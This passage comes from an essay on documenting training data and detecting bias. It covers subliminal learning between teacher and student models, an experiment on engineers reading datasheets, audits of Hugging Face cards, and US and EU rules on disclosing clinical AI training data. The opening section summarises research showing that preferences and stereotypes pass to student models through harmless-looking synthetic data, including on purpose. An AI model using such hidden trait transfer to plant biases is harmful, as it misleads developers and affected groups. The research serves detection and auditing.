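This can't be negative, whatever the input is about. As the student learns to imitate the teacher's numbers, it moves towards the teacher's weights in general, and can pick up the teacher's fondness for cats as a result. A similar account seems to hold when the trait comes from an instruction instead of further training. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which the instruction acted much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's internal calculations, and the student learned a similar vector.

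Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since found some transfer between such models, using small models and many combinations of training settings. They counted how often a student came to prefer the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did. The control students had trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

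| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

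All of these are well beyond chance, so the effect does not require a shared origin, but it is usually small without one. Many teachers and students do share an origin, because companies often build several products from one base model.

The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a training method that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the old ones unchanged. Transfer was strongest when this set was neither very small nor very large, and disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the student's standing instructions. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same instructions as in training, but in 12.9% when given none. LoRA is not essential, since Tang and colleagues got transfer after retraining all the weights of a small model.

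Ordinary text may transmit a model's preferences more reliably than numbers do. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) cites experiments in which a preference survived faithful paraphrasing and was transmitted even through text that openly contradicted it. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), numerical labels for an unrelated task transmitted preferences about pictures, including for certain facial attributes.

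*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied societal bias rather than a liking for cats or wolves. It found that stereotypes about social groups can pass to a student model through harmless-looking text from a deliberately biased teacher, whereas data from an ordinary teacher lowered the student's bias. Someone can therefore transfer societal bias on purpose, but none of these experiments shows a developer doing so by accident through data that appear neutral.

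### Inspecting the content or recording the source

A datasheet for one of these datasets could accurately report that it contains 10,000 lists of three-digit numbers, no personal information and no offensive content. A reader could not infer any preference from the datasheet or from the data itself. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the wider phenomenon as one in which human readers and language models used as judges see at most a slight trace of the trait.

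The trace can still be measurable. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in their Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in their OLMo models. A frequency table in a datasheet could therefore contain part of the signal, but nobody would recognise it as a preference for an animal.

A provenance record would be more useful if it named the model that generated the data, the instructions that model received and the base model it came from. Data statements and datasheets already cover data sources, so neither format would need much change. The record would not reveal a bias by itself, but readers could use it to identify which model to test and whether that model shares a base with the student.

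Testing the teacher only partly shows how biased the student will be. When Tang and colleagues moved the statements of preference from the end of the teacher's training documents to the beginning, the teacher was about as biased as before but passed on much less bias. They conclude that checking also requires examining the teacher's own training data, so the record would need to go back at least one more generation.

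Some training methods also make it easy to leave the teacher out of the record. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the training text and the teacher only supplies the probability of each possible next word, so an accurate account of who wrote the text would name only the student. Tang and colleagues found that preferences passed from teacher to student this way too, and that a few hundred distinct texts produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000.

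Researchers are working on ways to detect such traits without records. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that the changes the data would make to a student's weights correlate with the vector used to bias the teacher. This might help auditors who are looking for a particular bias. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies the trait from the student's weights after training. So far, though, researchers have mostly found these traits by questioning the student directly, and they knew what to ask because they had planted the trait.

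## Whether datasheets get written and whether readers notice bias in them

A datasheet can prevent bias only if the dataset's makers write it and a developer reads it and notices the problem. One of the few experiments with readers, from a doctoral thesis, concerns a set of photographs in which most faces are white and male, a well-known kind of bias.

### Face recognition for a jewellery chain

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, asked 23 machine-learning engineers to plan a project for a chain of jewellery shops. The chain wanted software to find faces in its security footage and then recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Each engineer received this brief and 171 photographs, which Boyd described as a random sample from a larger dataset. But the selection was deliberately skewed, with about 89% of the pictures showing people who looked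 white and 71% showing men.

Eleven of the engineers, picked at random, also received a datasheet in the format of Gebru and colleagues. Engineers who read it could learn that the photographs came from a website with mostly white, male users, that they had the same imbalance, and that the people in them had not necessarily consented to their publication.

The engineers worked on their own computers for about 25 minutes while thinking aloud. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with general questions about their plans and asking only at the end whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues. This order let Boyd distinguish engineers who raised a problem unprompted from those who needed a hint.

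| First mention of any ethical issue | 11 engineers with a datasheet | 12 engineers without |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to that question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The first row favours the datasheet, but the difference is not statistically significant. If datasheets had no effect, a result at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time (two-sided p ≈ 0.22 by Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples).

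The engineers' ethical issues also included matters other than societal bias, such as privacy and the harm of mistaking a shopper for a thief. Five of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised biased training data while they worked, compared with four of the 12 without one. That difference is well within chance (p ≈ 0.68), and an experiment would need roughly 250 engineers in each group to detect a true difference of this size reliably. (The thesis is slightly inconsistent about this issue, with 15 mentions in the text and 17 in the table.)

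More than half of the engineers with a datasheet did not mention the imbalance unprompted, although the datasheet stated it and the photographs showed it. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, which should have made the engineers more likely to notice. Boyd raises the possibility that some noticed the problem but thought it irrelevant to the task. If so, the datasheet's main benefit may have been to show engineers that such matters were relevant.

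Ten of the 11 engineers opened the document without encouragement, though three remarked on its length and left it for a while before coming back. The one who never opened it was also the only one who never mentioned an ethical issue.

### What readers inferred

A few readers inferred a bias from a plain factual entry, although the datasheet did not list that bias as a concern. One of them read that every image contained at least one face and wondered how the makers had checked. If they had used face-detection software, the dataset would contain only faces that were already easy for software to recognise. The creators of the IJB-A benchmark avoided detection software for the same reason. Another engineer highlighted a phrase about demographic representativeness and remarked that image processing often has trouble with skin tones. Boyd takes such cases as support for Bender and Friedman's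 view that plain facts about a dataset can prompt this kind of reasoning without a direct question about ethics.

Looking at the photographs did not always make up for the lack of a datasheet. One engineer, who had neither a datasheet nor a count of the faces, mentioned Joy Buolamwini's work on biased face recognition before opening the photographs, but then looked at them and called them "almost uniformly distributed".

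The datasheet could also reassure people. One reader thought its existence might mean that concerns about the data had already been raised. This reassurance did little harm, because the same reader then examined the ethical issues for over nine minutes, longer than anyone else.

### What they proposed to do

The four engineers who suggested looking for a different dataset all had a datasheet. This is the experiment's clearest difference (p ≈ 0.04 by the same test), but it was not one of the research questions, and with so many outcomes to compare, one could easily look significant by chance.

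Engineers who wanted to change the mix of people in the data disagreed about the right mix, and some had more than one aim.

| Aim | With a datasheet | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Match the shops' location or customers | 3 | 1 |
| Have equal numbers from each group | 0 | 4 |
| Match the US population | 1 | 1 |
| Match the criminal population | 0 | 1 |
| Reach similar accuracy for each group | 2 | 0 |

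These aims can conflict. A dataset that matches the shops' customers may still include too few people from a small group for the model to learn from. Matching the criminal population would carry over any bias in policing, because criminal records come from the police and courts. Only the last aim concerns how well the system works for each group, and checking whether it has been met requires subgroup testing. Just three of the 23 engineers proposed more testing.

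A reader who spots an imbalance in a datasheet can still respond to it badly, and some proposals would have made matters worse. One engineer suggested deleting the images on which the algorithm performed badly, which would hide the errors. Two considered darkening photographs of light-skinned people, though one had second thoughts because facial features differ too.

The interviews may have more practical value than the comparison between the groups. All 12 engineers without a datasheet named an ethical issue by the end, eight of them only once the interview had begun. Those eight evidently knew enough to recognize an issue, but the task alone did not prompt them to think of one. Boyd concludes that simply asking engineers about ethical issues could achieve a good deal, but expects that people would learn to answer "no" if the question appeared on every form. Boyd therefore suggests asking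 at irregular intervals.

This approach suits biases that engineers have already heard of. It would probably have helped less with the hospital algorithm that predicted costs, because an entire industry had accepted spending as a sensible label.

### People who have to fill in the answers

The engineers in this experiment read a datasheet that somebody else had completed. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues studied how practitioners fill out datasheets themselves. The researchers interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company, had them answer the full list of datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently worked with, and then interviewed them again.

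The practitioners thought documentation was useful for tasks such as finding datasets and helping new colleagues start using them. But they did not connect the questions with the harms that datasheets aim to prevent. They paid more attention to whether they had approval to use a dataset than to whether they should use it and what might go wrong. They were unsure how much detail to give and had trouble judging what an outsider would need to know. When they could not answer a question, they typically did not ask for help.

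Treating a datasheet's questions as routine paperwork could easily weaken its warning about bias. Someone who answers the question about subpopulations this way may report ages because the file has a column for them, and never consider skin tone.

Heger and colleagues caution that their study does not evaluate datasheets. They gave people every question in a single Word document and left out the guidance on when to answer each one. The datasets also already existed, so the interviews cannot show whether people collect better data when they read the questions first, as Gebru and colleagues want them to. The interviews do suggest that the questions need some explanation. Heger and colleagues recommend telling writers how particular features of a dataset can cause harm and what they could do about it.

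### What dataset makers have published

Hugging Face, a website where developers share datasets and models, gives each dataset a page called a dataset card and suggests what to write on it. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all the cards on the site as of March 2023. Of 24,065 datasets, only 7,433 (30.9%) had a card with anything on it. These accounted for 95% of downloads, so a typical user was much more likely to download a documented dataset than the 30.9% figure suggests.

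Popular datasets had fuller cards. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86% had text in all five of the suggested sections, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. But even in the top 100, only 2.1% of the text was in the section on social impact, biases and other limitations, while descriptions of the dataset and its structure took up 69.8%.

The share of words is a crude measure of whether a card could warn of bias, because one line that identifies the label can be more useful than a page of general remarks about society. But the section on how the makers created the dataset, where a reader would look for the source of the data and the annotators, was also consistently short. Yang and colleagues found that makers who did write about limitations could be quite specific. One card reported that women made up less than half of the speakers in most of its languages.

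These figures are more than three years old, and the number of datasets on the site was then doubling every 18 weeks. More recent audits have mostly examined model documentation.

### What model cards reveal about training data

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (December 2025) reported on 100 model cards from Hugging Face. More than 90% covered the model's architecture and measured performance, while about 60% addressed bias and fairness, often superficially. The cards were also hard to compare because developers put usage information under 97 different headings.

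A good datasheet does little to help someone who doesn't know which datasets a model was trained on. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) collected the records of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025 for *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*. Only 136,890 of the records (7.1%) listed the model's training datasets. More (29.6%) listed its base model, so a reader could sometimes trace the data through that model.

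The count covers only the card's machine-readable fields, and some developers may describe their data elsewhere on the card. Some declared datasets also can't be traced. Jewitt and colleagues found 12,514 distinct dataset names among models that at least one user had liked and those models' ancestors, and could match 10,193 of the names to a dataset on the site.

They mainly study licences, but their results suggest that documentation tends not to be passed on from a dataset to the models trained on it. They examined 58 cases in which a model was trained on a dataset that came with a full licence text and a copyright notice. Only 16 of the models kept the notice. Developers who drop a notice that licences commonly require them to preserve may be no more careful about passing on a voluntary datasheet.

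Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, found a higher rate of disclosure among models that people use. They used software to convert the documentation of the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads into AI bills of materials, which are standard lists of a model's components. The software found dataset names for 39.35% of the models, technical limitations for 16.74% and a safety risk assessment for 9.76%.

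The gap between 7.1% and 39.35% is probably due more to the choice of models than to a sudden improvement, since widely used datasets also had fuller cards. Of the models that cited a research paper, 64.93% also named a dataset, compared with 35.35% of the others.

Some of the figures from this audit are less reliable. The software found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models. This is hard to believe because about 60% of the cards examined by Mamirov and colleagues discussed uses for which the model was unsuitable. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the software extracts information may affect which fields appear. Counting filled fields can also overstate documentation. Almost every record had something in the description field, but only 211 had more than placeholder text there.

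Most documentation on Hugging Face is voluntary, so companies legally required to publish summaries of their training data are a separate case.

### Sources described better than users

Checking fitness for context from documentation alone requires descriptions of both the data and the people a model or test is for. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) looked for both in October 2026 in the public documentation of 11 text benchmarks and five collections of captioned images. Two people scored each on whether the documentation omitted a topic, only mentioned it, or backed it with something others could inspect, such as a data field or a written procedure.

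All 16 documented where their content came from in a form that others could inspect. All 16 also mentioned the intended users or setting, and nine mentioned the annotators, but none gave inspectable documentation of either. A hospital checking whether a medical benchmark suited its own clinicians could therefore learn that the questions came from professional examinations, but not which clinical settings the scores apply to.

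Missing details of this kind can affect which systems appear to do well. Of the 16, only four mentioned conventions such as spelling, date format or units of measurement, and in all 11 text benchmarks most of the detectable conventions were American. Nayeem and Rafiei rewrote correct answers from DROP, a reading test, using a different spelling, date format or time format without changing their meaning. The official scoring program accepted all the original answers as exact matches but only 33.3% of the rewritten ones. They tested a small number of answers, so the true drop could be anywhere from 36 to 92 points. Even a 36-point drop would seriously penalize a system that writes dates in its users' format rather than the test's.

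### Little evidence from the tools' designers

Researchers have proposed many ways to improve documentation but have seldom tested whether the documents work as intended. *From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres et al., 2026) reviewed 59 publications selected from 1,582 search results. Fifty-one proposed a tool or format, and the other eight studied existing ones in practice.

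Most of the publications offered little evidence that their tools achieved their aims. Designers who wanted dataset makers to reflect rarely measured whether the makers reflected more. Those who wanted to help readers scrutinise data did not show that readers did so faster or better. Boyd's experiment is one of the few exceptions the review names. The tools may still work, but developers have little basis for choosing among them.

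The review also found that 30 of the 51 proposals did not mention involving the people who would use or be affected by the tool. Only two described both asking these people for their views and using the answers in the design. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues recommend that researchers pause the design of new tools until they have worked out with companies what documentation should accomplish and who will do the work, which can be considerable. One publication in the review reports that creating a template for FactSheets, a related format for AI systems, can take six to 24 hours.

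### Scores for documentation

One proposed remedy is to grade datasets and their documentation. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), in *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, argue that the questions in a datasheet are too open-ended for anyone to measure the quality of the answers. They add that people who use datasets seldom consult datasheets, and that the checklists at research conferences let authors answer only "yes", "no" or "N/A". As of 2025, the main computer-vision conferences did not require or promote datasheets.

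Winata and colleagues' alternative, DataRubrics, assesses a dataset on ten dimensions, including its source, annotation and quality checks. They applied it by hand to 100 papers submitted to the datasets track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and used language models to apply it to papers from several other conferences.

Mamirov and colleagues built a system that searches the web for a model's documentation and has three language models vote on whether each topic is covered in detail, only mentioned, or absent. Grading the documentation for 50 models cost less than $3 in total. At that price, a regulator or customer could check thousands of documents for gaps, and do so again whenever a developer released a new version.

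Readers could learn little about bias from a high score, though. DataRubrics does not include bias among its ten dimensions. Mamirov and colleagues' 100-point scale gives three points for fairness and bias tests, so a developer could skip them and still score 97. Even with different weights, completeness would be a poor guide to whether a dataset is suitable. A clear entry for the hospital algorithm's label would have earned full marks, because scoring completeness means checking that a label is described, not questioning the choice of label.

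### Automation and reflection

Another remedy is to have software write some or all of the documentation. Of the 51 tools in the review, nine are fully automated and 17 combine automation with human input. Both types have become more common in recent years. Practitioners interviewed by Heger and colleagues wanted automation wherever possible, partly to keep documents up to date as the data changed.

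Gebru and colleagues object that automation would remove the reflection that datasheets are meant to prompt. If a program fills in the answers, nobody has to ask whether the annotators understood the dialect or why the team chose a particular label. There is some evidence that this is a real loss. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues report that one shortened datasheet left out the reflective questions and that its designers did not discuss the consequences.

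But the objection holds only if answering by hand makes people reflect. The 14 practitioners answered by hand and still did not see how the questions related to harm. This suggests that manual work alone is not enough, although it was not a fair test because they answered after the fact and without the full guidance.

Automation also suits some entries much better than others. A program can update the counts every night, but it cannot supply the makers' reasons for their choices unless someone wrote them down. A language model asked to fill the gap may invent an answer, so a person has to check its work. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues conclude that automation often moves documentation work elsewhere and makes it harder to see.

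Some tools in the review combine checklists and machine-readable fields with open questions, for instance about the dataset makers' standpoint. This saves effort on routine entries and leaves the makers to answer the questions that need judgement. They would still need the guidance that Heger and colleagues recommend, because an open question alone does not tell them which features of the data could harm someone.

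## The US rule on disclosing how clinical AI was trained

Much of the documentation on Hugging Face is voluntary, and many developers never write it. For nearly two years, the United States has required similar documentation for software that makes predictions about patients. Vendors have had to describe their training data, explain how the data suits the places where hospitals will use the tool, and report what they did about fairness. The government has repealed the requirement, effective December 28, 2026.

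The requirement came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the US health department that runs a certification programme for electronic health records. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Certified software supports care by more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

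ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), a rule usually called HTI-1, added conditions for predictive tools in these records, such as sepsis alerts. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls these conditions the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records. Vendors had to comply from January 1, 2025.

### What vendors had to disclose

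For each predictive tool, HTI-1 lists 31 "source attributes". People often call the result a model card, though it also covers much of what a datasheet does. These are the attributes that bear most directly on bias:

- the inclusion and exclusion criteria that shaped the training data
- whether the tool uses race, ethnicity, language, sexual orientation, gender identity, sex, date of birth, social circumstances or health assessments as inputs
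- how representative the training data are on those same variables, covering at least the ones that the tool uses as inputs
- how relevant the training data are to the intended deployed setting
- how the developer tried to make the output fair and to reduce bias
- external validation, meaning who tested the tool on data from another source, where, how and on which patients
- measured accuracy and fairness, both on data from the original source and on outside data

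The entry on the deployed setting is nominally a fitness-for-context check, but vendors write it for the setting they expect, which may not resemble a particular customer's hospital.

Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the duty applied only to vendors of certified record software, and only for predictive tools they supplied as part of that software. If a hospital built its own tool or bought one from another company, the record software had to provide a place for the same information, but the rule did not require anyone to fill it in. ONC also decided against requiring the software to flag missing information about another company's tool, according to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*.

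The information had to be in plain language and available to "a limited set of identified users" at the hospital. The public could see only a summary of how the vendor managed risks such as unfairness.

Vendors could mark some attributes as unavailable, including all those covering external validation and results on outside data. The rule probably had to allow this, since a vendor cannot report a test that nobody has run. But it made the most useful evidence optional, because in the medical cases described earlier, only results from a second site showed for which patients a model failed.

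Certification bodies examined whether the software could display and store the attributes, but nobody had to check that the answers were right. HTI-1 did not require anyone to repeat the vendor's tests. It also set no minimum for representativeness or fairness, so a vendor could truthfully report a large gap between groups and keep its certificate.

### A card for an invented model

Suppose a vendor offers a tool that predicts which patients will be readmitted within 30 days of discharge, so that nurses can phone those at highest risk. A small rural hospital with many Black patients is considering switching it on. The hospital's committee reads the following entries.

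| Attribute | The vendor's entry | What the committee can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion and exclusion criteria | Adults discharged from four city teaching hospitals, 2019 to 2022, with at least a year of earlier records | People who seldom see a doctor are missing |
| Demographic inputs | Age and sex | The tool does not use race directly, but other inputs may be proxies for it |
| Representativeness | 54% female, median age 61 | Nothing about race, which the vendor may omit because it is not an input |
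| Relevance to deployed setting | A broad mix of conditions, typical of US hospitals | The vendor expects the tool to work in most places |
| Approach to fairness | Removed race from the inputs and compared accuracy for men and women | No comparison by race |
| Fairness, original source | AUROC of 0.78 for men and 0.79 for women | The tool ranks patients about equally well within each sex at the city hospitals |
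| External validation | Not available | No evidence from any other hospital |
| Fairness, outside data | Not available | No evidence from any other hospital |

The card is useful because the committee now has good reason to doubt that the tool suits rural patients and knows it would have to run its own test to find out. Without the card, the committee might have had only a sales presentation.

The card does not reveal that the tool underrates Black patients. In this example, the training data count a patient as readmitted only if they return to one of the same four hospitals. Of the white patients, 16% go back to some hospital within 30 days, and 5% of those go somewhere else. Of the Black patients, 20% go back, and 40% of those go somewhere else, perhaps because they live further away. The recorded rates are therefore

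white patients: 0.16 × 0.95 = 15.2%

Black patients: 0.20 × 0.60 = 12.0%

Every entry in the table is true, but a model that fits these records well will tend to give lower scores to Black patients, who are more likely to need the phone call.

HTI-1 required much more detail about who was in the training data than about the label. None of the 31 attributes directly covers how the data recorded the outcome. The closest is a description of the tool's output, where this vendor could write "risk of readmission within 30 days, from 0 to 100". The vendor must also list known limitations, but it can list this one only if it has noticed it. Likewise, the developer of the algorithm that predicted costs could have described its output as a risk score.

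### What is known about use

Record vendors that wanted to keep their core certification had to update their software by the end of 2024. In its *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Information Session* (2025), ONC estimates that its whole package of proposed cuts would save more than 1.4 million hours in the first year, an average of 4,000 hours per developer, which implies about 350 developers. At most that many vendors owed hospitals a card, because a vendor with no predictive tool had nothing to disclose. Certification also shows only that the software has somewhere to put the information, so even a full list of certified products would reveal little about the quality of what was entered.

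The main claim about whether anyone read the cards comes from ONC, which said clinicians rarely opened them during care and gave this as one reason for repeal. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay critical of the repeal, accepts that they rarely did.

The claim is plausible, but "rarely" could mean several things. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 clinicians and a committee of ten that approves new software. If all ten study every card and no clinician opens one, about 0.5% of potential readers have opened the cards. That would look like failure in the usage logs, even though the cards would have informed every decision about which tools to switch on. To judge use fairly, we would need to know how often committees opened the cards before a purchase, and how often they then asked for a test, changed the settings or rejected the tool.

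The requirement had also been in force for just under a year when ONC proposed repealing it on December 29, 2025. Many hospitals would not have bought a new predictive tool in that time.

### From proposal to repeal

The proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), known as HTI-5, came from the office then called ASTP/ONC. It would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven. One of the revisions was to "fully remove" the model cards.

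The final rule, which ONC released on October 26, 2026, removes 14 criteria, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged. ONC abandoned 20 of the removals it had proposed, but went ahead with the one that concerned AI. In *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, Pennic (2026) reports that vendors no longer have to display source attributes, keep them up to date, or follow the federal requirements for managing the risks of their predictive tools.

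Most of the final rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. A few provisions take effect on January 1, 2027. Nonalgorithmic gives the December date for the model cards, which matches the timing in ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*. The disclosure duty is therefore still law in early December 2026, though vendors have little reason to put much work into it.

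### The government's reasons

Besides citing low use, ONC argued that the compliance burden discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. In the proposal, ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's wish to deregulate AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. Tom Keane, the head of ONC, said that certification should set the minimum that healthcare needs without becoming a limit.

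The burden is real, but ONC's totals do not show how much of it comes from the model cards. ONC estimates that the final rule will save $1.55 billion in present value, or $108.1 million a year. That is about $309,000 a year for each of 350 developers, for all the changes together. The estimate for the much larger proposal was $1.53 billion. Unless ONC changed its method, the 20 criteria it decided to keep must have accounted for very little of the saving, and most of it must come from the changes that survived, including the one to the model cards.

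ASTP/ONC wrote in the proposal that it did not expect the changes to alter how vendors build the capabilities that certification had covered. This makes sense for functions that hospitals would demand anyway, such as recording a family's medical history. But the repeal saves only the cost of certifying model cards unless vendors also stop writing cards of the same quality, in which case they save more but hospitals lose information.

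Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision-support tools in health records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. The remaining safeguard is the health department's 2024 nondiscrimination rule, which requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use traits such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Vendors no longer have to list those inputs on the model card, but hospitals will still have to identify them. A list of inputs would not be enough to catch bias anyway, since the cost algorithm disadvantaged Black patients without using race.

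### The replies

According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the cards. Some commenters argued that ONC had misjudged who the readers were. They said a doctor won't look up inclusion criteria while treating a patient, and that the hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams are the ones who need them. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency in the final rule but still removed the requirement.

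I find the commenters' point persuasive. The wording of HTI-1 supports it, since access for a limited set of users makes more sense for a committee than for clinicians at the bedside. People also seem more willing to open such a document when they have a decision to make, like the engineers in Boyd's experiment. Still, this shows only that committees had a use for the cards, not that they used them.

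The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to a nutrition label in a letter to ONC about the proposal. Nutrition labels work best for shoppers who already know what to avoid, but many hospitals do not check their models for bias, so they may not have anyone who knows what to look for on a card.

Hospitals do seem to want help with this. In June 2026, health department leaders summarised responses to a separate request for information on AI. Olsen (2026) reports in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that the sector had asked for support with governance and evaluating AI tools. A model card would meet only part of that need.

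Vendors of electronic health record software were more pleased, and their trade group, the EHR Association (2026), welcomed several of the changes on the day the rule came out. Its statement praised ONC for dropping some proposals that had worried its members but did not mention model cards, so it is not evidence that vendors found the cards in particular a burden.

### Unread cards and uninformative ones

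ONC argues both that people did not open the cards and that the cards had little value, and these claims need different evidence. If the cards failed because people did not open them, the content might still be useful, and ONC could have asked vendors to send the cards to purchasing committees or cut them to a page. Those changes would achieve nothing if the cards would have failed even with careful readers, and hospitals would then lose little from repeal.

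The evidence on the first claim concerns clinicians at work, who were probably the people least likely to read the cards. It has almost no bearing on the second claim. The cards had not been shown to be useful after one year, but that would be expected if they were useless or if they were useful and nobody had studied them.

The second claim can only be tested on cases where the bias is known, and in those cases the answer depends on which attributes the vendor filled in. Descriptions of the training data would have given at most a partial warning, as with the skin model that became less fair in Colombia. If a vendor had measured fairness at several sites independent of the original hospitals and reported the results on the card, a committee could have seen the gap without having to infer it. HTI-1 included a field for those results but let vendors leave it blank, so even perfect compliance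 would not have fully tested what disclosure can do.

In a recent Medicare pilot in six states, companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare will approve certain treatments in advance. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and the total rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit and Nonalgorithmic discusses. The clinicians approved about 58% of the requests that the software had not. Some of these may not be errors, if the software is meant to pass doubtful cases to a person. A model card could have disclosed that the companies earn part of their pay from savings on denials, which would be a good reason for suspicion, but it took a record of actual decisions to show how often the clinicians disagreed with the software.

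### What hospitals can still ask for

After December 28, a hospital that wants the 31 attributes can make them a condition of purchase. Nonalgorithmic recommends this and suggests asking for them again whenever the vendor updates the model. The essay also advises hospitals to monitor the tools and record how often staff override them.

A large health system can probably insist on such terms, while a small rural hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard contract. The small hospital is also less likely to test models on its own patients, and has too few of them to measure a gap between groups precisely. A vendor's disclosure may have been the only information about bias such a hospital would ever get, which is the best argument for having kept the rule and made the external test results compulsory.

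## Training-data duties in the EU AI Act and California law

Under the US rule, a vendor could report that its training data did not resemble its customers' patients and still keep its certificate. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, makes unsuitable data a breach in itself for systems it classes as high-risk. For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the Act requires only a public summary of the training data, and California has a similar requirement for generative AI. Companies have already published summaries, but the duty for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027.

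### What Article 10 requires of the data

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* covers the data that providers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market. The provider's data practices must cover eight matters, each shown here with a known fault it might have exposed.

| Point | What the provider must deal with | A fault of this kind |
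|---|---|---|
| (a) | Design choices | A single alert threshold for sepsis that catches far fewer cases among young patients |
| (b) | Collection and origin of the data, and the original purpose of any personal data | Tweets gathered by searching for hate-speech terms |
| (c) | Preparation, such as labelling and cleaning | Annotators who take African American English for abuse |
| (d) | Assumptions about what the data measure | Medical spending as a measure of need |
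| (e) | Availability, quantity and suitability of the data | A face benchmark in which 4.4% of people are darker-skinned women |
| (f) | Biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination, especially where outputs affect later inputs | Sepsis alerts that prompt the very orders by which hospitals later count sepsis |
| (g) | Measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases | A fairness correction that widened the gap in cardiac units |
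| (h) | Gaps in the data that prevent compliance, and how to fill them | Safety datasets with no original Hausa text about self-harm |

Point (d) is especially useful because it concerns the label, which none of the 31 attributes in the US rule covered directly. The developer of the cost algorithm would have had to consider the assumption that spending measures need. Writing an assumption down makes it easier to question, but the developer might still not have questioned this one, since the whole industry shared it.

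The article then requires the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, in view of the system's intended purpose. It doesn't give a number for "sufficiently". A provider might take it to mean that the data should match the population, but by the formula of Rolf and colleagues, a small group may need more than its share. The article allows this, since a provider can meet the standard with a combination of datasets. Error-free data can still have a badly chosen label, as the hospital's spending records could all have been correct.

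Article 10 also makes a fitness-for-context check compulsory. The data must take account of the particulars of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where the provider intends the system to be used. The skin model that moved from two US states to Colombia is a geographical example. A change of context could be as small as a move from general intensive care to a cardiac unit. The behavioural setting differs if patients in one place tend to take fever medicine before they see a doctor. The functional setting differs if a hospital wants early warnings of sepsis from a model that learned to recognise cases doctors were already treating.

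But the provider defines the intended purpose, and so decides which setting its data must suit. If it names hospitals in Germany, this clause does not require it to consider a clinic in Sicily. The provider can also take account of a setting without testing the model there, and two hospitals with identical descriptions can still differ in how symptoms relate to disease.

### The technical file

Providers must also keep a technical file, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what it must contain. The file must include "datasheets" that describe the training data's provenance, scope and main characteristics, and how the provider obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned the data. It must also explain what the provider designed the system to optimise and the assumptions behind the main design choices. Finally, it must include signed and dated test reports, measures of potentially discriminatory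 effects, and the system's accuracy for the specific groups it is meant to be used on. The file therefore combines a datasheet with a model card, and providers have less freedom to omit unfavourable information than vendors had under the US rule.

For the cost algorithm, this file would have stated that the system predicts spending, the same clue an informed reader would have found in a datasheet. But the file's accuracy figures for each group would have been reassuring.

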